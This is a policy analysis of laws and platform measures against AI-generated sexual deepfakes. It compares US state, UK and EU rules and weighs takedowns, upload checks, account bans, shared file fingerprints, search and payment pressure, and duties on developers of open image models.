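The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), or Act 827, does cover developers. The state's attorney general can sue the "provider or developer" of an image generator that someone used to make a sexual deepfake, if the generator works from prompts and lacked reasonable safeguards. Victims can sue too, and the Act doesn't repeat the safeguards condition for their suits. Read literally, that would let a victim sue a developer who took every reasonable precaution, though a court might not read it that way. The Act also doesn't define "provider" or "developer". If someone made a fake with a base model,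 an adapter and an app, a victim could try to sue the maker of any of them, or the hub that supplied the files.

Ding and colleagues compare Arkansas's law with a Tennessee law on tools designed to make prohibited material. An undressing app that nobody had used could violate Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. A general image model that someone had misused could violate only Arkansas's. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law against letting people use a website, app or program to undress someone in a picture. Ding and colleagues read it as covering apps but not the models inside them.

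British law comes closest to covering model files. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to cover an adapter. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the thing was for that use, so a disclaimer on the download page may not help the uploader. People who took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use have a defence. A host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out.

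Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult is also an offence in Britain. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes plans to make both priority offences under the Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take precautions without waiting for complaints. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a further duty on platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. A separate offence concerning generators of child sexual abuse images covers possession as well as supply, so it would apply to files on a user's own computer. It had not come into force by August 2026.

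*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems from being marketed in the EU if they are intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if they can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images "without requiring significant technical modification". It has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

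How regulators interpret "significant technical modification" will affect what developers of open models must do. The first Stable Diffusion's filter was trivial to switch off, so a filter like that would presumably not be enough to comply. Training an adapter takes some skill, but loading a ready-made one takes a few clicks. If regulators consider loading an adapter a minor change, developers will have to guard against adapters that other people publish. If they consider it significant, a developer could comply by releasing a base model that can't make such images by itself. It is also unclear whether the ban covers the adapter itself, because the ban applies to AI "systems", which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them.

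| Law | Image | App or other tool | Model file | Hub | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing or threatening to publish it | No | Not mentioned | Probably, but only for images | No |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Making or distributing it | Yes, through civil suits | Only through suits against its maker or supplier | Unclear | Yes |
| UK offences | Making or requesting it | Yes | Yes, if it is for making such images | Only if it knows and doesn't remove the file promptly | Yes, if the model is for making such images |
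| EU ban | Only through the use of a banned system | Yes | Unclear for an adapter alone | Unclear, unless it runs the system itself | Yes, for a system that lacks safeguards |

All these provisions concern sexual images. None of them prohibits publishing a language model simply because someone has removed its refusals.

They are also too new for anyone to know how well they work. On 3 December, a day after the EU ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Regulators had barely had time to act, so repeating the count in a few months would be a useful test.

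### Do explicit laws deter people?

Writing for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Shultz describes a preliminary study of whether the names of about 2,200 legislators from eight democracies appeared on two dozen deepfake sites. Legislators from countries that explicitly prohibit sexual deepfakes were "meaningfully less likely" to appear. Shultz takes this as a sign of mild deterrence, although gender predicted who appeared far better than anything else he tested.

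Although the study covers 2,200 legislators, it has effectively only eight observations for this question, because everyone in a country lives under the same law. The eight countries also differ in many ways besides their laws, such as how many women are in parliament and how well the sites' users know their politicians. A site with mostly American viewers would probably feature more American politicians regardless of other countries' laws. The search found only dozens of names, so a few prolific uploaders could have changed the result. Search engines may also hide more of these pages in countries with strict laws, which would lower the count without lowering the number of fakes.

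Counting the same legislators before and after their country passed a law would be much better evidence, especially if compared with countries that passed none. But the laws mostly punish people who make or share images, so even evidence that they deter people would be little help in deciding whether hubs should remove models.

### Complaints and checks before publication

The simplest rule would extend the 48-hour duty to models, so that an actress could make a hub delete an adapter trained on her face. This would cost the hub little because it would examine only what people reported. But it would do little for people who don't know that a model of them exists, and it wouldn't cover undressing tools, which depict nobody in particular. Little activity would move to other hubs, mainly because users could often find a similar model on the same hub, as they could on Hugging Face. Britain's rule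 is better suited to tools because anyone can alert the host. A list of links like the one journalists sent Hugging Face would presumably count as giving the host knowledge.

Such a rule would need a way to reverse mistaken removals. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform isn't liable for removing lawful material in good faith, but it may face FTC enforcement if it ignores a valid request. The Act also gives the uploader no procedure for objecting. A cautious company would therefore delete anything someone complained about, including a parody or a model of someone who had agreed to it. The cost of an appeals process would be modest, since hubs get far fewer uploads than social networks.

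Checking models before publication avoids the main weakness of removal, which is that people keep their copies, as they did with GPT-4chan. A hub could look for known faces in sample pictures, read the tags or generate a few test images. Civitai apparently kept photorealistic models of children off its site while hosting thousands of models of celebrities, so checks can work when a hub strictly enforces a narrow rule. Some uploaders would disguise what their models do, and those who were rejected could still go to a less strict hub or a private group, where most of their models would probably find fewer users.

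False alarms would be the main cost. Suppose that a hub receives 10,000 uploads a month, of which 300 are abusive, and that its check catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

300 × 0.90 = 270 abusive models flagged
9,700 × 0.05 = 485 harmless models flagged

Although the check is fairly accurate, nearly two-thirds of the models it flags would be harmless. Someone would have to review about 755 models a month, or the hub would block hundreds of innocent uploaders. A large company can afford reviewers, but a small hub might ban all models of people instead. Hubs could reduce the work by checking a model only once it became popular, but by then many people would have copies.

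### Banning repeat uploaders

Deleting files one at a time makes little sense when the same accounts keep posting them. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded celebrity models to Civitai, half posted only one each. If the site had stopped everyone after their second model, it would have had at most:

1,402 × 1 + 1,402 × 2 = 4,206 models

That is about 12 percent of the 34,439 it actually had. The calculation assumes nobody opened a new account, and some people surely would have. But the uploader who posted 975 models would have needed 488 accounts, which is a lot of work for someone earning a few cents per model in tips. Determined uploaders would probably move to another hub, so the fall across all hubs would be smaller unless several enforced similar rules.

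Closing accounts that post prohibited models probably achieves the most for the effort of the options here, because a hub can do it with records it already has. It works less well where people don't need accounts, as on 4chan. It can also punish people for a small part of what they do. For example, uncensored copies made up only about 1.4 percent of one large redistributor's language models. A hub could instead block such an account from posting the prohibited kind of model, and close it only if the owner persisted.

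### Sharing file fingerprints

When Civitai deleted its models of real people, it could have sent other hubs a list of the files' hashes, which are codes computed from their contents. A hub can check an upload against a long list almost instantly, without knowing whom the model depicts, and renaming a file doesn't change its hash. Hugging Face could probably have used the list to block most of the reuploaded copies.

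Exact matching fails once someone alters the file, because these hashes are designed to change completely with even the smallest edit. An adapter with slightly different numbers, or just a different description stored inside it, will draw the same face but won't match the list. Systems for finding abusive photos avoid this problem by computing the hash from how a picture looks, so a resized copy still matches.

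A hub could do something similar for adapters by comparing how they change the base model. An adapter's effect depends on the product of its two matrices, BA, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so comparing the products would catch copies that comparing the files would miss. The hub could also generate test pictures with a suspicious adapter and compare the faces. Either method takes much more computing than looking up a hash, and neither would recognise a new adapter as a copy if someone had trained it from scratch on the same woman.

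Archivists would eventually alter their files, so a shared list would work best in the first weeks after a takedown, which is also when most copying happens. The equivalent for images already has legal backing in Britain, where the removal duty covers copies of a reported image and the government can set up a "do not share" list for platforms, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). No law described here requires hubs to share fingerprints of models.

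A shared list has two risks. If one hub adds a harmless model by mistake, every other hub will block it too, so each entry should include a reason, and the uploader should be able to file one appeal that covers every hub. The list could also help people find surviving copies, so hubs would have to restrict who can see it.

### Removing models without warning

Archivists may have saved so few of Civitai's models of real people partly because they had little notice. The evidence for this is weak, but acting quickly takes a hub little effort, and a long warning gives people time to copy everything.

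Deleting files without warning harms people who use them for lawful projects. A hub could avoid most of this harm by blocking downloads immediately but keeping the files for a month or two. Uploaders could appeal during that time, and the hub could restore models it had blocked wrongly. Archivists would get no extra time to copy the files because downloads would already be blocked. The main drawbacks are the cost of storage and about a month of disruption for people whose software depends on a blocked model.

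Unlike a hub's takedowns, laws can't take effect without warning. The EU published its ban on undressing tools on 24 July 2026, more than four months before it applied, so anyone who wanted to save the tools had plenty of time. American platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour rule. A hub that expects a new law to prohibit some of its models would therefore do better to block them early than to wait for the deadline.

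### Search, payments and the rest of the supply chain

Ding and colleagues argue that punishing individuals won't prevent abuse on a large scale while the technology stays easy to find and use. They call the current approach a game of whack-a-mole, in which one image, app or model disappears and another replaces it. They want lawmakers and companies to consider the whole supply chain and how action at one point affects the others.

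Search engines are an obvious place to start. In one audit, a researcher ran 6,000 Google searches for 100 public figures. When the search paired a name with a common word for fakes, the first page of results nearly always included a deepfake site. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from such material. Hiding sites from search results would mainly affect newcomers, including teenagers who are curious but not very determined, because people who know a site's address could still visit it, and most visits to the leading undressing sites are direct. Search companies would also have to avoid hiding news, research and advice for victims that use the same words.

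The attorneys general also asked six payment companies to stop serving sellers of these tools. Sellers can switch to cryptocurrency, as Civitai eventually did for sexual content, but some customers won't use it, so the pressure may still reduce sales. It can also restrict more than the tools it targets, because payment companies decide in private and have reason to avoid anything controversial. Tensor.Art, for example, restricted pornography in general as well as models of celebrities.

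App stores have more precise control because they review each app. A report that Ding and colleagues cite found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos. Together, the apps had 705 million downloads, although many users may have wanted them for something else. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Such a threat can make a developer add safeguards that Apple couldn't build itself, while people who use the app for other things keep it.

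If search engines, app stores and payment companies all acted in the same week, users would have fewer places to go, but nobody could tell which measure had worked. Companies could instead start a few weeks apart, or in different countries, while researchers tracked visits to the sites. That would delay some protection but provide the evidence missing from nearly every case so far.

### Duties on developers of base models

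Kamachee and colleagues think developers should do much more before releasing a model's weights. They conclude that a developer who neither effectively filters sexual content out of its training data nor adds adequate safeguards foreseeably contributes to harm it could have reduced. They contrast Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI released in April 2022. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and could suspend users. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for NCII.

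Most of those safeguards worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. A developer who releases open weights can filter the training data and try to make the model resist retraining, but can't block prompts on other people's computers. The EU regulation partly allows for this. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning data, training a model to refuse, and filtering its output. When people get around these safeguards, the corrections the developer is expected to make depend on how the system was released.

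Requiring developers to filter training data would affect few companies and could make every later adapter for sexual images harder to produce. But users might stay with older models, as they did when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out, or choose one from a developer who ignores the rule. Filtering can also make a model worse at drawing people. A developer's statement that it filtered the data guarantees little, as the case of Wan showed, so a rule should require developers to test what the model can do, including after a small amount of retraining, and to publish the results.

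### Free expression, research and openness

Most sexual images that people make with AI may well be lawful, since many depict imaginary adults. The EU ban does not apply to these, or to cartoonish pictures and images whose subject has explicitly consented. Hubs tend to go further than the law. Civitai deleted every model of a real person, including innocuous ones and any that an adult performer had made of herself. Such a broad rule is easier to enforce because a hub can't easily verify consent, but it also blocks people with lawful uses.

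Takedowns also hinder satire. A model of Vladimir Putin could produce a political joke or a fake nude, and deleting it prevents both. A hub could instead keep the model on its own servers and let people generate pictures there, with a filter that blocks sexual images. Satirists could still use the model, and nobody could download it and remove the filter. The hub would have to pay for the computing, and many supporters of open models would dislike letting it decide what was acceptable. Still, for models of public figures, this seems better than deleting them or offering the files to everyone.

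Researchers need to be able to test dangerous models. The British law on intimate image generators includes defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom, but no separate defence for academic research. A university team that retrained a model to see whether its safeguards survived might have a good defence, but its lawyers might still advise against the project. For child abuse image generators, the UK government proposed a power to let approved organisations hold them for testing. A similar power for other models would remove much of the uncertainty.

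Gorwa and Veale describe the practice of restricting downloads to approved users. This suits uncensored language models better than deletion does, since security researchers have good uses for them. An approved user could still repost the file, but casual users would have a harder time getting it, and the hub would have a record of who had received a copy. Gorwa and Veale also discuss licences that forbid misuse, but Kamachee and colleagues consider such terms practically unenforceable once people have the weights.

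Small developers have reason to worry about vague duties, because a student who publishes an image model can't hire lawyers and testers the way a company like Alibaba can. Arkansas's law has no exception for small developers, and a court can award punitive damages and the victim's legal fees. Lawmakers could limit testing duties to widely used base models and require everyone else only to avoid building tools for abuse and to respond to complaints.

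Finally, takedowns can push people into private channels, where researchers and police see less. Much of what is known about models of real people comes from Civitai's public records, which no longer include them. This loss matters, but it is a weak reason to keep abusive models online, because watching people download them doesn't protect the women they depict. A hub can also save the records before it deletes the files. Lawmakers could require large hubs to keep a dated list of removals, with file fingerprints and past downloads, and to give approved researchers access to the list.

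Outsiders would have to check those records. Shultz describes thousands of Facebook ads for undressing apps whose advertisers entered false or unverifiable names in fields required by EU law. In ads aimed at Singapore and Taiwan, the same fields contained information that looked genuine. He suggests that Meta may have tolerated the false entries in Europe, or that the Asian rules are easier to enforce.
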